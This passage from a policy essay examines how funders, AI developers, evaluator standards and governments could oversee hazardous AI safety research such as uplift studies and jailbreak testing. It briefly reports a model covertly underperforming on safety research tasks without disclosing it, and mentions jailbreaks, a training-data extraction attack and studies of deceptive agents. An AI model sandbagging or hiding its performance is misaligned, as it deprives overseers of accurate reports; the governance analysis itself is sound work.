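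Funders also get involved before a study starts, when its designers can still replace a dangerous task with a harmless one. By the time a conference asks about ethics, the volunteers have already taken part and the transcripts exist. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) make this argument in *ESR* for Stanford University's system of review, and add that voluntary checklists reach only the people who choose to use them.

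### Institution first, agency second

The U.S. government's 2024 dual-use policy, since replaced, divided the work of review between the funder and the institution. The lead scientist first checked whether the project involved a listed agent and a worrying kind of result, such as resistance to treatment, and flagged this in the grant application. The agency judged the proposal's scientific merit as usual. If it was considering funding the project, it notified the scientist's institution, whose review committee confirmed or corrected the scientist's assessment, weighed the risks against the benefits and drafted a plan to contain the risks. The agency then checked the committee's work, and the experiments covered by the plan could not begin until the agency approved it.

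Projects that might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen needed a third review, by a panel from the parent department of the agency considering funding them. The panel's members had to come from offices that did not report directly to the head of that agency.

This process would be slow for a chatbot trial. After classifying a project, the institution had up to 90 days to send the agency its plan, and the agency aimed to respond within another 90. But the sanction was strong, because an institution that broke the rules could lose federal money for its other life-science research as well as for the project itself.

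The policy also made two allowances that would suit small groups. An institution could use a commercial committee or one at a neighbouring institution instead of forming its own. If a foreign institution could not provide a suitable committee, the agency could do the first review itself. A private funder could offer the same kind of first review to a person working alone.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

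Since 2020, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) has released certain grants only after the researchers have completed an Ethics and Society Review. This review is closer to what an AI safety funder would need, because it covers computer research and looks at harm to society.

Applicants submit a short statement with their proposal. The statement describes the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, then sets out general principles for reducing those risks and explains how the study's design applies them. HAI judges the proposals on merit and sends only those it would like to fund to the review panel. At least two panellists read each one, usually one from the applicant's broad field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and privately score their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying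 projects. It clears some applicants at once and asks the others to respond to its concerns, by email or in a meeting, until it is satisfied. It then makes a recommendation to HAI, which makes the final decision.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six of the large projects and from 10 of the 35 small ones, and it eventually supported every project. Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey. All were willing to repeat the process, and 58% thought it had influenced their design. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is fairly weak. A few interviewees had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review, and researchers' opinions of their own designs don't show whether the panel prevented any harm.

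The panel never turned anyone down, so its review could have been a formality, but some of the changes it prompted were specific. For example, after panellists asked whether an AI tutor would replace teachers, the team building it committed to designing for a classroom with a teacher present. The panel asked less of a project to detect stress at work. The researchers explained how they would protect their data but not what might happen once employers could buy the technology, and the panel settled for a promise to discuss privacy in their papers.

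By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) to the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic research outside medicine. Deliberate misuse came up as a risk in 61% of HAI's projects. One team wanted to build an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised that somebody could use it to design poisons. The researchers offered to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted more. The researchers then consulted federal officials, companies and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. When they reported back, the panel began developing its own framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine. A form with fixed questions would probably not have led to this work.

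The approach can also work on a larger scale. The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme put every proposal it was considering for funding through an ethics procedure. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, applicants filled in a checklist, and at least two outside experts examined each project that needed full screening.

### What AI safety funders ask for now

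Funders of biology have made the clearest promises. Signatories of NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) commit to reviewing biosecurity and biosafety before they award money and to checking on researchers afterwards. The compact suggests grant clauses that would require researchers to report accidents and risky changes of plan, and would let the funder review publications and suspend payment after a serious violation. Each signatory decides how to carry out the compact. Sentinel Bio, one of the funders with a seat on Active Site's advisory board, was a founding signatory, according to NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding*.

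NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks* (2026), written with Coefficient Giving's support, turns the first of these promises into a procedure. Funders quickly screen the proposals they have shortlisted, assess the risky ones in detail, and agree on precautions with the researchers. If a project could do widespread harm, the researchers must show, among other things, that no safer study would serve the same public-health purpose. They also need a plan for handling sensitive results before publication, and another for pausing work and notifying the funder if they find something unexpectedly dangerous.

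Neither of the two large uplift studies would get that far. The first screening question is whether the work is entirely on computers, as the study by SecureBio and Scale AI was. For such work, funders must use other guidelines because NTI is still writing its own. The next questions, like a university dual-use committee's review, focus on dangerous organisms. They cover pandemic pathogens, more dangerous versions of existing agents, and agents of unknown risk. Active Site's trial involved a laboratory but used none of these, so a funder would probably have sent it for ordinary ethics and safety checks.

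The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for biosecurity proposals, fits this research much better. It invited uplift studies, offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project and accepted independent researchers. Applicants had to explain how they would store sensitive data, who could access it, and how they would identify and manage security-sensitive findings, including unexpected ones. They also could not mislead outside laboratories without the laboratories' informed consent, which matters when a study tests whether an AI agent can trick a supplier. The fund preferred open publication but allowed applicants to argue for restricted access.

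A lone researcher would benefit from having to answer these questions. But "ethics" was one of eight selection criteria, and the call asked for a plan but not for anyone's approval of it. Another criterion required a robust plan for getting feedback from the wider research community, which could conflict with keeping a finding quiet.

The UK's Alignment Project judged initial applications on their relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, and on whether the team could deliver. Applicants had to consider "potential risks" under feasibility, but none of the five criteria dealt specifically with ethics or misuse. An expert "research sponsor" helped each shortlisted applicant improve the proposal, and a panel that did not include that sponsor then assessed it. The AI Security Institute also publishes its *DSIT-AISI Grant Funding Agreement*, so applicants can read the terms before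 they apply. The institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, according to *The Alignment Project*, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

Coefficient Giving's biosecurity call of April 2026 was open to anyone, including people working independently, and applications began with a form of at most 500 words. The announcement mentions no ethics approval or publication review. Staff may still raise these later, because they planned to investigate selected projects further and might help applicants adjust them. A grant agreement can also contain terms that a public call leaves out, but researchers planning a study can't prepare for a condition that appears only in the contract. Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, also accepted individuals in 2026 and offered grants of up to $5 million or more, according to *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*.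 A grant of that size could easily pay for a review.

Funders can also make research safer by choosing the question. In an earlier call, Open Philanthropy asked for estimates of the risk of a biological catastrophe "without creating information hazards". It suggested treating the biological details of a threat as a black box and estimating risks within hypothetical scenarios, which would keep researchers from working out details that could leak.

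### Fiscal sponsors and fellowship programmes

Some funders will not pay a person who has no organisation. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) requires applicants to be affiliated with a university, research body, nonprofit or company. A researcher without an affiliation may need a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers the money.

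The sponsor, a charity, may be the only institution behind the project. In one common arrangement, the project legally becomes part of the charity and its staff become the charity's employees, so the charity has good reason to care what they do. In another, the project stays separate and the charity passes the grant on. Either way, under US tax law, the charity is expected to keep control over how the project spends the money. It therefore already has the power to ask for a review, even if it has nobody who could carry one out.

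A sponsor ordinarily handles payroll, accounts and insurance, usually for a small percentage of the grant. A 10% fee on an $80,000 grant would bring in $8,000, which wouldn't leave much to pay a virologist. But a sponsor with twenty AI projects could arrange for all of them to use the same commercial IRB and keep two or three specialists on call. Under the federal policy of 2024, a university that passed part of a grant to another institution had to make sure that its partner followed the same rules, for instance by writing them into the contract. A funder could ask sponsors to do the same for every project they administer.

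Fellowship programmes such as MATS have a different advantage because an experienced mentor often sees the work in progress. The mentor can notice when a harmless project starts to produce working jailbreaks, which a grant officer reading an annual report would miss. But mentors may share the credit for a striking paper, so a programme would do better to have someone else decide on publication. Fellowships also end, often within months, while the transcripts stay on the fellow's laptop. A programme could require fellows to delete hazardous files or hand them over before they leave, and could name a person for former fellows to consult. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports many individual researchers, could also name someone for its grantees to consult.

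### An illustration: conditions for an uplift grant

Suppose a funder gives a nonprofit $400,000 to test whether a chatbot helps novices find mistakes in virology procedures. The conditions below are invented for illustration, and no funder has adopted them as a set.

| Stage | Condition |
|---|---|
| Signing the agreement | The team names an outside biosecurity reviewer with no role in the study and no financial interest in the models. The funder agrees to the choice, pays the reviewer and releases 20% of the grant for planning. |
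| Before recruitment | An IRB approves the study or confirms in writing that it is exempt. The reviewer approves the tasks, the likely information hazards and the plan for storing conversations. The funder releases another 60%. |
| Changes to the plan | The team tells the reviewer before it adds a model or a task. The reviewer answers within five working days. |
| Halfway through | An independent statistician checks the results. If novices with AI match experts on any task, the team pauses and alerts the reviewer and the funder, without putting details in an email. |
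| Before publication | The reviewer reads the draft within 15 working days and may remove operational details. Neither the reviewer nor the funder may remove a finding because it embarrasses a company. A second reviewer, named in the agreement, settles disputes. |
| Closing the grant | The paper states who reviewed the study. The team deletes the hazardous files or moves them to secure storage, and the funder pays the last 20%. |
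| Breach | The funder may suspend payment and inform other funders. |

Most of these terms have precedents. Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant RFP* (2025), for example, allows larger grants to be paid in stages, each dependent on completing the one before. The rules on changes and pauses adapt NTI's. The terms include a statistician because the investigators in a careful trial may not know the results while it is running, as Hong and colleagues did not, and so can't tell when to stop.

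Review would add little to the budget. At WCG's prices, an IRB would charge about $6,000 for a study with two amendments. If the reviewers and the statistician together spent 40 hours on the project at $150 an hour, their time would cost another $6,000, bringing the total to about $12,000, or 3% of the grant.

A funder's conditions are weakest at the publication stage. The funder has most power before it pays, but the worst information hazard may appear only when the study is over. By then this team would have received $320,000. If it published against the reviewer's advice, it would lose the last $80,000 and, probably, any chance of another grant from the same funder. Paying monthly in arrears, as the Alignment Project normally does, gives the funder more control throughout, but a small nonprofit may not have the savings to pay its staff first and claim the money later.

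### Work without a grant, and funders without experts

A funder can't set conditions for work that costs almost nothing, such as FAR.AI's $24 jailbreak or the MJ Rathbun experiment. Supporters can reply that large uplift studies cost far more, and that a grant agreement can cover everything an organisation does, including side projects it pays for itself. The 2024 federal policy tried something similar by telling agencies to use what authority they had to make grant-holding institutions oversee their privately funded research too. Such conditions could cover cheap work by nonprofits, but not by hobbyists.

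Another worry is that grant-makers are not equipped to judge the hazards. A team can't explain much about how it will protect its data in a 500-word form, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team has offered fellowships in which junior grant-makers help lead its investigations of proposals. In both precedents, however, the funder relied on other people for much of the expert judgement, and only had to find competent reviewers and withhold the grant until they had finished. Stanford HAI suggests that the National Science Foundation could add one or two reviewers to an existing panel, which may take less time than creating a separate process.

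Reviewers also depend on what applicants tell them. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that applicants have little incentive to describe possible harms when a funder's criteria emphasise public benefit. At Stanford, early applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers began to require a plan for reducing each risk. This makes evasion harder. Holding the review after the merit decision probably helps too, because applicants no longer have to look safer than their rivals. But an applicant can still leave out the most worrying risk.

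### Competition between funders

Strict funders may lose applicants to lenient ones. If four funders refuse a project as too dangerous, it can still go ahead if a fifth accepts it, which is the unilateralist's curse again, with funders in place of researchers. Coefficient Giving says it wants to "spend more and spend faster" because it considers the problems urgent, and a funder in a hurry may see an extra review as an unacceptable delay.

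As a partial remedy, NTI's compact suggests that funders share records of the research they have declined to support. They would have to do this carefully, because a list of projects too dangerous to fund is itself an information hazard, and a refusal based on a misunderstanding could count against a researcher with other funders. Applicants should at least be able to see the reason for a refusal and respond to it.

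Every researcher in the Stanford survey would have accepted review again, which is some evidence that it need not drive people away. But those researchers worked at a university and were used to committees. A nonprofit with two months of savings might reasonably choose whichever funder answers first. A single form accepted by all the main funders would help more than a stricter rule at any one of them, because a group that had passed one review would not have to start again for the next grant.

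Agreement among funders would create a different danger. If a few foundations relied on the same three reviewers, those reviewers could block a line of research without explaining why. Researchers can sometimes appeal a university committee's decision, but they have no right to a grant.

### When AI companies pay

The conflict of interest is strongest when a funder makes the models being studied. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are among the Alignment Project's funders, and each funder may score applications by its own criteria. Thinking Machines, an AI company, runs its own grant programme. Its *Safety Research Grants* lists relevance, feasibility, sound measurement and simplicity as criteria, and offers grantees model access and regular check-ins. A company that funds research on its own models could use a hazard review to delay a paper that made its safeguards look weak, and outsiders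 would struggle to tell whether the delay was meant to protect the public or the company's sales.

The AI Safety Fund promised in its call for proposals that it was independent of its funders and that criticism of them would not rule out a proposal. A separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at the time. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the Forum, which is the AI developers' industry body, has managed the money directly since Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The promise may still hold, but it now depends more on the companies choosing not to interfere.

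The fund's grantees in December 2025 included Apollo Research, whose own rules forbid it to accept grants from a company whose models it evaluates. The grant may comply with those rules because it came from an industry fund rather than a single company, but it shows how hard it is for even a careful group to stay financially independent of the industry.

The best protection is to take the decision about hazards away from the funder, as the federal policy did for the most dangerous pathogen research. A company could pay for the reviewer without choosing them or reading the draft first, and the contract could forbid the company to suppress unfavourable results. Philanthropic funders need a similar rule, though they may have the opposite bias. A foundation that gives money to reduce AI risks may find an alarming result more useful than a dull one, and so be too willing to see it published.

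## Control through access to models, and the case for a safe harbour

Commercial developers in effect review outside research by controlling access to their models. Every prompt passes through their computers, so they can refuse it, keep a copy or close the account of the person who typed it. They can do this to hobbyists as well as nonprofits, and to work that funders can't attach conditions to because it needs no grant, such as finding a jailbreak for $24.

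### How developers decide who may test what

AI companies' basic means of controlling outside research is the contract that every user accepts. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. The terms generally forbid attempts to draw out harmful content, which make up nearly all of a jailbreak study. A company can respond to a breach by suspending the account or suing.

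Suspension is the more common worry. Midjourney banned Reid Southen, a film artist and one of the paper's co-authors, while Southen was showing that its image generator would reproduce scenes from well-known films. Longpre and colleagues complain that companies have closed researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or any way to appeal. Suspension is a late and blunt form of review, because the company reacts to prompts without having seen the research plan behind them.

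Some companies also run researcher access programmes, in which applicants describe a project and the company's staff decide whether to support it. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. Applicants without connections might hear nothing, or be rejected without explanation. Longpre and colleagues concede that small teams with long backlogs, rather than favouritism, may explain some of this.

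Developers now vet people before giving them access to the most hazardous abilities. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.2 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Life scientists apply through one verification programme and computer-security teams through another, and Anthropic decides. It doesn't list there what applicants have to show. SecurityWeek reports that organisations must meet strict security requirements for Project Glasswing, a related scheme for protecting critical infrastructure, and that Anthropic is expanding access alongside US government partners.

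An AI safety nonprofit fits awkwardly into these categories. SecureBio could plausibly apply as a life-science group, but a team that studies deceptive agents is neither a biology laboratory nor a security department. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* does list safety testers among the company's priorities for later expansion, along with infrastructure providers and the maintainers of critical open-source software.

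After users are approved for Mythos, Anthropic by default keeps their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. This should help it notice a stolen account, but it also creates a second copy of every hazardous answer and may let the company see unfinished research about its own product. Anthropic plans to offer an alternative in which the automated monitoring runs on data that stays in the customer's own systems.

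Access matters enough that organisations lobby for it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that groups had spent two months pressing Anthropic for access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview, which by then had gone to more than 200 companies and governments. OpenAI had a similar two-tier system for security researchers. A person working alone is unlikely to lobby as effectively as an organisation.

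Developers can also influence a study's design without running a formal programme. Participants in Active Site's trial used models with the safety classifiers switched off, which the three developers presumably had to agree to. If one had refused, the trial would have tested something different, even with committee approval.

### Credentials instead of case-by-case decisions

A developer could replace some of this discretion with a published rule. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, starts from the problem that a dangerous question and a legitimate one can be identically worded. A model that refuses "How to modify a virus to avoid immune detection?" may still answer a question about which features of viral proteins human antibodies recognise. An attacker can assemble a harmful answer from several such harmless ones, but a model that refused all these questions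 would be useless to virologists.

Wybitul proposes checking users' credentials before giving them high-risk information. The developer defines risk categories, and a program called a classifier assigns the model's answer to one of them as the model generates it. If the answer falls into a high-risk category, such as advanced bioengineering or chemical synthesis, the system checks whether the user has the right credential. A user without one gets a refusal that explains which verification is missing. The system allows borderline answers but logs them for later review. It also logs the answers it gives verified users, and the model still refuses clearly harmful requests from everyone.

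In the simplest version, the credential for high-risk subjects consists of an email address at an organisation and confirmation from an authorised representative that the person works there. Companies that already verify identities would check it. Wybitul also proposes building the classifier into the model as a small expert module. The model would need this module to answer virology questions, and activating it would trigger the credential check. Researchers have tried the underlying training method on smaller models, but don't yet know whether it would work on a large one.

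Public requirements would help outside researchers by letting them find out in advance what they need to get access. But the rule favours people affiliated with institutions, and Wybitul acknowledges that it could make access unequal. A fiscal sponsor could perhaps vouch for someone working alone. Affiliation is also a weak guide to how carefully a project is run, since Sage's staff would have passed the check easily and AI Village would have gone ahead unchanged.

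Uplift studies raise a further problem because they test what people without expertise can do. The novices would have no credentials of their own, so the research team would have to lend them its access. A sensible developer would then want to know who the novices were and what they planned to ask, which would bring back case-by-case review. The exemption for clearly harmful requests would also leave jailbreak researchers no better off, because those are the requests they need to make.

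### Managed access to a hazardous result

Controlling access can also protect what a study produces. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, in a project led from Microsoft, reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins and other harmful proteins so that the screening software used by DNA suppliers often failed to recognise them. They worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing. The paper could describe the weakness and the fix, but releasing the full data and code would have helped anyone trying to get round even the fixed software.

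They gave that material to IBBIS, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, an independent body in Geneva, which has sorted it into tiers by hazard. A scientist who wants it must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. Biosecurity experts review the request, and an approved applicant signs an agreement on the material's use before receiving it. Microsoft paid for an endowment to keep the scheme running, and the plan covers what happens if the material stops being dangerous or if IBBIS closes.

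Under this arrangement, someone other than the authors decides who gets access, whereas SecureBio itself decides who gets access to its BioTIER questions. The arrangement would suit a small nonprofit that has finished an uplift study and has no secure place for thousands of chat logs. Few such groups could pay for an endowment, though one archive could serve many of them. Managed access also starts only after the hazardous material exists, so it can't replace a decision about whether to produce it.

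### The case for control by developers

When a novice using a chatbot comes across something dangerous hours into a session, the developer can see the conversation and stop it within seconds. An IRB or a funder never sees it. The developer can also fix the flaw in the model, which no ethics committee can do.

The risk of theft is also a good reason to choose testers carefully. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes third-party assessment as something developers arrange "where appropriate", and says it can add independence and expertise that a company lacks. On this view, the developer decides when to bring in an assessor and how much to show them. The developer also bears much of the blame if something goes wrong, as when onlookers held Anthropic responsible for an email that Sage's agent had sent.

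All this makes developers good at noticing misuse but gives them no special ability to judge research. Anthropic can check that a biology laboratory exists without knowing whether its volunteers understood a consent form, and developers have no reason to check consent as part of a verification programme.

### Why critics don't want companies choosing their examiners

Longpre and colleagues accept that companies have to deter misuse, but they object that the rules for doing so also let a company decide who may find fault with it. They compare generative AI with social media, where platforms used their terms of service to restrict researchers and journalists and sometimes sent legal threats. AI companies have even more control, because the best-known models require an account and only the company and the individual user can see the model's responses.

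The damage they describe goes beyond the researchers who lose access. Others see what happened and choose safer subjects, perhaps testing mild prompts instead of the offensive or dangerous ones that matter more. Some share a serious flaw only with a few friends because they don't know what a company will tolerate, so the public and other developers don't hear about it. Researchers whose work depends entirely on one company's goodwill have the most to lose. This account rests on informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so it doesn't show how common these reactions are, but the conflict of interest exists either way.

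At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit-turned-company Humane Intelligence, also criticised a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they picked, and proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators.

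Longpre and colleagues want developers to make two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they follow the company's published rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Because companies can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker who claims to be one, Longpre and colleagues suggest letting trusted universities or nonprofits approve the accounts. Failing that, they want companies to give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

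Letting nonprofits approve accounts would also give a shared review committee a sanction that its members would fear. If the committee's approval came with an account that developers had agreed not to suspend, losing the account would end the project. The committee would have to take account security seriously, since these protected accounts would be worth stealing.

A safe harbour stops a company from punishing researchers, but somebody else still has to decide whether the research is too dangerous. The US Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research, which Longpre and colleagues extend to AI, requires work "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". But a court or company would normally apply that test after the research was done, and a researcher could meet every reporting rule while keeping a file of working jailbreaks on an unencrypted laptop.

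*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a second paper by Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, recommends that people who find flaws in AI systems disclose them as computer-security researchers usually do, by telling the maker privately and agreeing a date for publication. In 2023, for example, a team led by Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it print pieces of its training data, including people's contact details. The team told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

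The paper proposes three changes. Researchers would submit a standard report, so the recipient can reproduce the flaw and judge who it might harm. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover all kinds of flaw, with legal protection for people who use them. A shared centre would pass reports to everyone affected, since one jailbreak may work on several companies' models. If such a centre had existed when Barton-Cooper reported a chemical-weapons jailbreak to xAI, someone outside the company would have known about it and could have chased xAI for an answer.

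### What companies and lawmakers have adopted

The fullest adoption of a safe harbour so far is in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Its safety chapter commits signatories to giving some independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models, including versions with few safeguards. Signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against those evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. They can't delay publication for more than 30 business days unless publishing would materially increase the risk.

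Evaluators lose this protection if, among other things, they intentionally disrupt the service or use their access for something that poses a significant risk to public safety. This is one of the few rules that deal with a hazard created by the evaluator. But signatories set the criteria for choosing evaluators, so the protection is stronger for those they choose than for uninvited ones. The EU's AI Office is now working on which evaluators should count as qualified and independent, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop on this.

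Progress elsewhere has been uneven. Several developers promised years ago not to sue people who report ordinary security flaws, such as a leak of customers' data, but a model that explains how to make a poison is not that kind of flaw. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to report flaws, published a safe-harbour statement for AI research that its clients can adopt for their own systems. No leading developer appears to have let an outside body approve researchers' accounts.

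American law has changed even less. The Justice Department's policy against charging good-faith security researchers dates from 2022 and was written with conventional hacking in mind. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI trustworthiness research from the federal ban on breaking digital locks, partly because it thought the companies' terms of service were the real obstacle for researchers. SB 53's protections for reporting dangers cover employees but not outside researchers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) collects many proposals on independent assessment of AI systems, which is a separate issue from protecting researchers whom nobody commissioned.

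### A standard for evaluators

Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of outside testers that the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance*. In December 2025, the forum published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations with a checklist that evaluators complete. METR and SecureBio are among the groups that have used it.

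AEF-1 is mainly about independence. As SecureBio applies it, an evaluator must have enough access to reach a sound conclusion, disclose conflicts of interest, keep control of its methods and writing, and explain its results in enough detail for readers to interpret them. The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, thinks these protections are full of holes. The checklist asks whether evaluation staff *simultaneously* work for the developer or a direct competitor, so it misses someone who left last month or has a job offer in hand. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. In METR's assessment of Anthropic before the company's share offering, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the correct answer to the checklist's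 question was still "No". (Bak-Coleman found this in METR's own disclosures, so METR had gone further than the checklist required.)

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't remove the pressure on evaluators to protect their future access. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may not be invited back, and no disclosure form will show whether that risk softened the wording. This seems the most serious of the criticisms, because adding questions to a checklist would fix the others.

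The standard appears to do much less about hazards created by the evaluator. SecureBio lists withholding dangerous information among the ways it complies with AEF-1, so the standard does allow evaluators to protect sensitive results. But SecureBio puts the right to modify or decline an evaluation when protections against misuse are inadequate in a separate list of practices it added itself. In its account of AEF-1, SecureBio mentions no ethics approval for volunteers and no test of whether a study should happen.

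Meeting the demand for access adds to the hazard. SecureBio asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, so that it can measure what the model could do if someone defeated the safeguards. This is good science, but it leaves the evaluator holding answers that no ordinary customer could get. AEF-1 was written more to show that those answers are trustworthy than to keep them secure.

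### Evaluators who work inside the labs

Developers can keep hazardous material safe by never letting it leave their building. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access to its staff and internal systems. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that this allows deeper assessments under stronger security than testing from outside. A small nonprofit can use a security office it could not afford itself, and in return it works under the company's rules.

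Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The protocols cover a secure on-site workplace, disputes, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had already published principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix a problem before it is made public.

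The terms of access are fairly tight. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six evaluators working at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The rule for conversations with staff is stricter. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it another way, such as from logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

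Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Many safety researchers told NPR much the same (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). GovAI had recommended continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter, which is far more than a pilot of a few weeks provides.

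The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. It would let companies redact material only for a limited time and for a few reasons, including public safety, so a company could still withhold an information hazard. The letter also says embedded evaluation should complement wider access for independent researchers. That matters a good deal to researchers who work alone, because companies offer embedded positions to established organisations.

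In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. The model can therefore limit the work of researchers whose access OpenAI has approved, without their knowing.

### Models that anyone can download

None of these controls works on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The developer can't see prompts, suspend accounts or withdraw copies, and its licence terms are hard to enforce against users it can't identify. Users can also often remove the model's safeguards through further training.

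Some hazardous research needs open weights. Wang and colleagues could hardly have put their biased medical models online for others to inspect if a company had kept the weights private. Anyone can train deception into a downloaded model without the developer's permission, with or without a safe harbour.

Access control protects best while a dangerous ability exists only in closed models. Once an open model has the same ability, a researcher who was refused access to a closed model can use the open one instead, and so can an attacker. Strict access rules may also push careful researchers towards models that nobody monitors. The delay before open models catch up still has some value, because developers and governments can use it to prepare, and outside testers with early access can tell them what to prepare for.

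## The view that governments should authorise the most dangerous work

The main argument for giving governments the final decision on the most dangerous work is that the law applies even to a researcher who runs an open-weight model on their own computer and needs nothing from a developer, a funder or a committee. A statute can bind companies, nonprofits and hobbyists alike, and a state can demand records, search premises and prosecute people who break the law. Some laws, such as the select-agent rules, already bind private researchers in this way. The Deception Research Levels would involve a government body at level 4, but only to receive notice.

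Governments also have information that outside reviewers lack. How dangerous a result is depends partly on what attackers already know and which step they are stuck on, and intelligence agencies keep much of this information secret. Without it, a committee of virologists might approve a paper that supplied the missing step, or suppress one that contained nothing new to weapons programmes.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. American law treats much information about their design as secret even if a private citizen works it out, so a company can't easily check whether its chatbot is giving secrets away. The National Nuclear Security Administration tested Anthropic's models at the company's request, and in August 2025 the two announced a classifier they had built together to detect dangerous nuclear conversations. An outside researcher would need similar help to judge a nuclear result.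 The argument is much weaker for other hazards, since people could see what was wrong with AI Village's emails without a security clearance.

### The 2025 executive order and private research

President Trump's May 2025 executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, mostly concerns federal funding, but section 5 covers research done without it. The order gave the White House science office 180 days to develop a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" privately funded gain-of-function research and other life-science research that could seriously harm society. If the government lacked the necessary powers, the office had to propose legislation by the same deadline. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, previous policies had not covered research without federal funding.

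The deadline passed in November 2025, and neither document seems to have been published. According to the dual-use policy of July 2026, stopping all such research would require a new statute. The policy leaves the question of private funding to a working group.

Under the U.S. policy, a single independent government body must assess any federally funded project that could turn out to be dangerous gain-of-function research and make a recommendation to the funding agency. Its members will cover subjects from microbiology to cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement, and intelligence agencies will be able to share information. Each year, the body may also audit up to 25% of the cases in which researchers declared that their work was *not* dangerous. RAND's self-review has no equivalent check on a researcher who answers "no" to the first question. The agencies had until mid-October 2026 to set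 up the body, and CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the full policy was due to take effect in mid-November.

Congress may extend controls on synthetic DNA to private buyers before it does anything about private experiments. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027. The combined law would make every supplier screen its orders and check its customers, whoever funds the research. This is a practical way to reach people who work alone, because a government can inspect suppliers much more easily than it can find all their customers. But the law wouldn't affect research that doesn't involve ordering DNA.

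### The Risky Research Review Act

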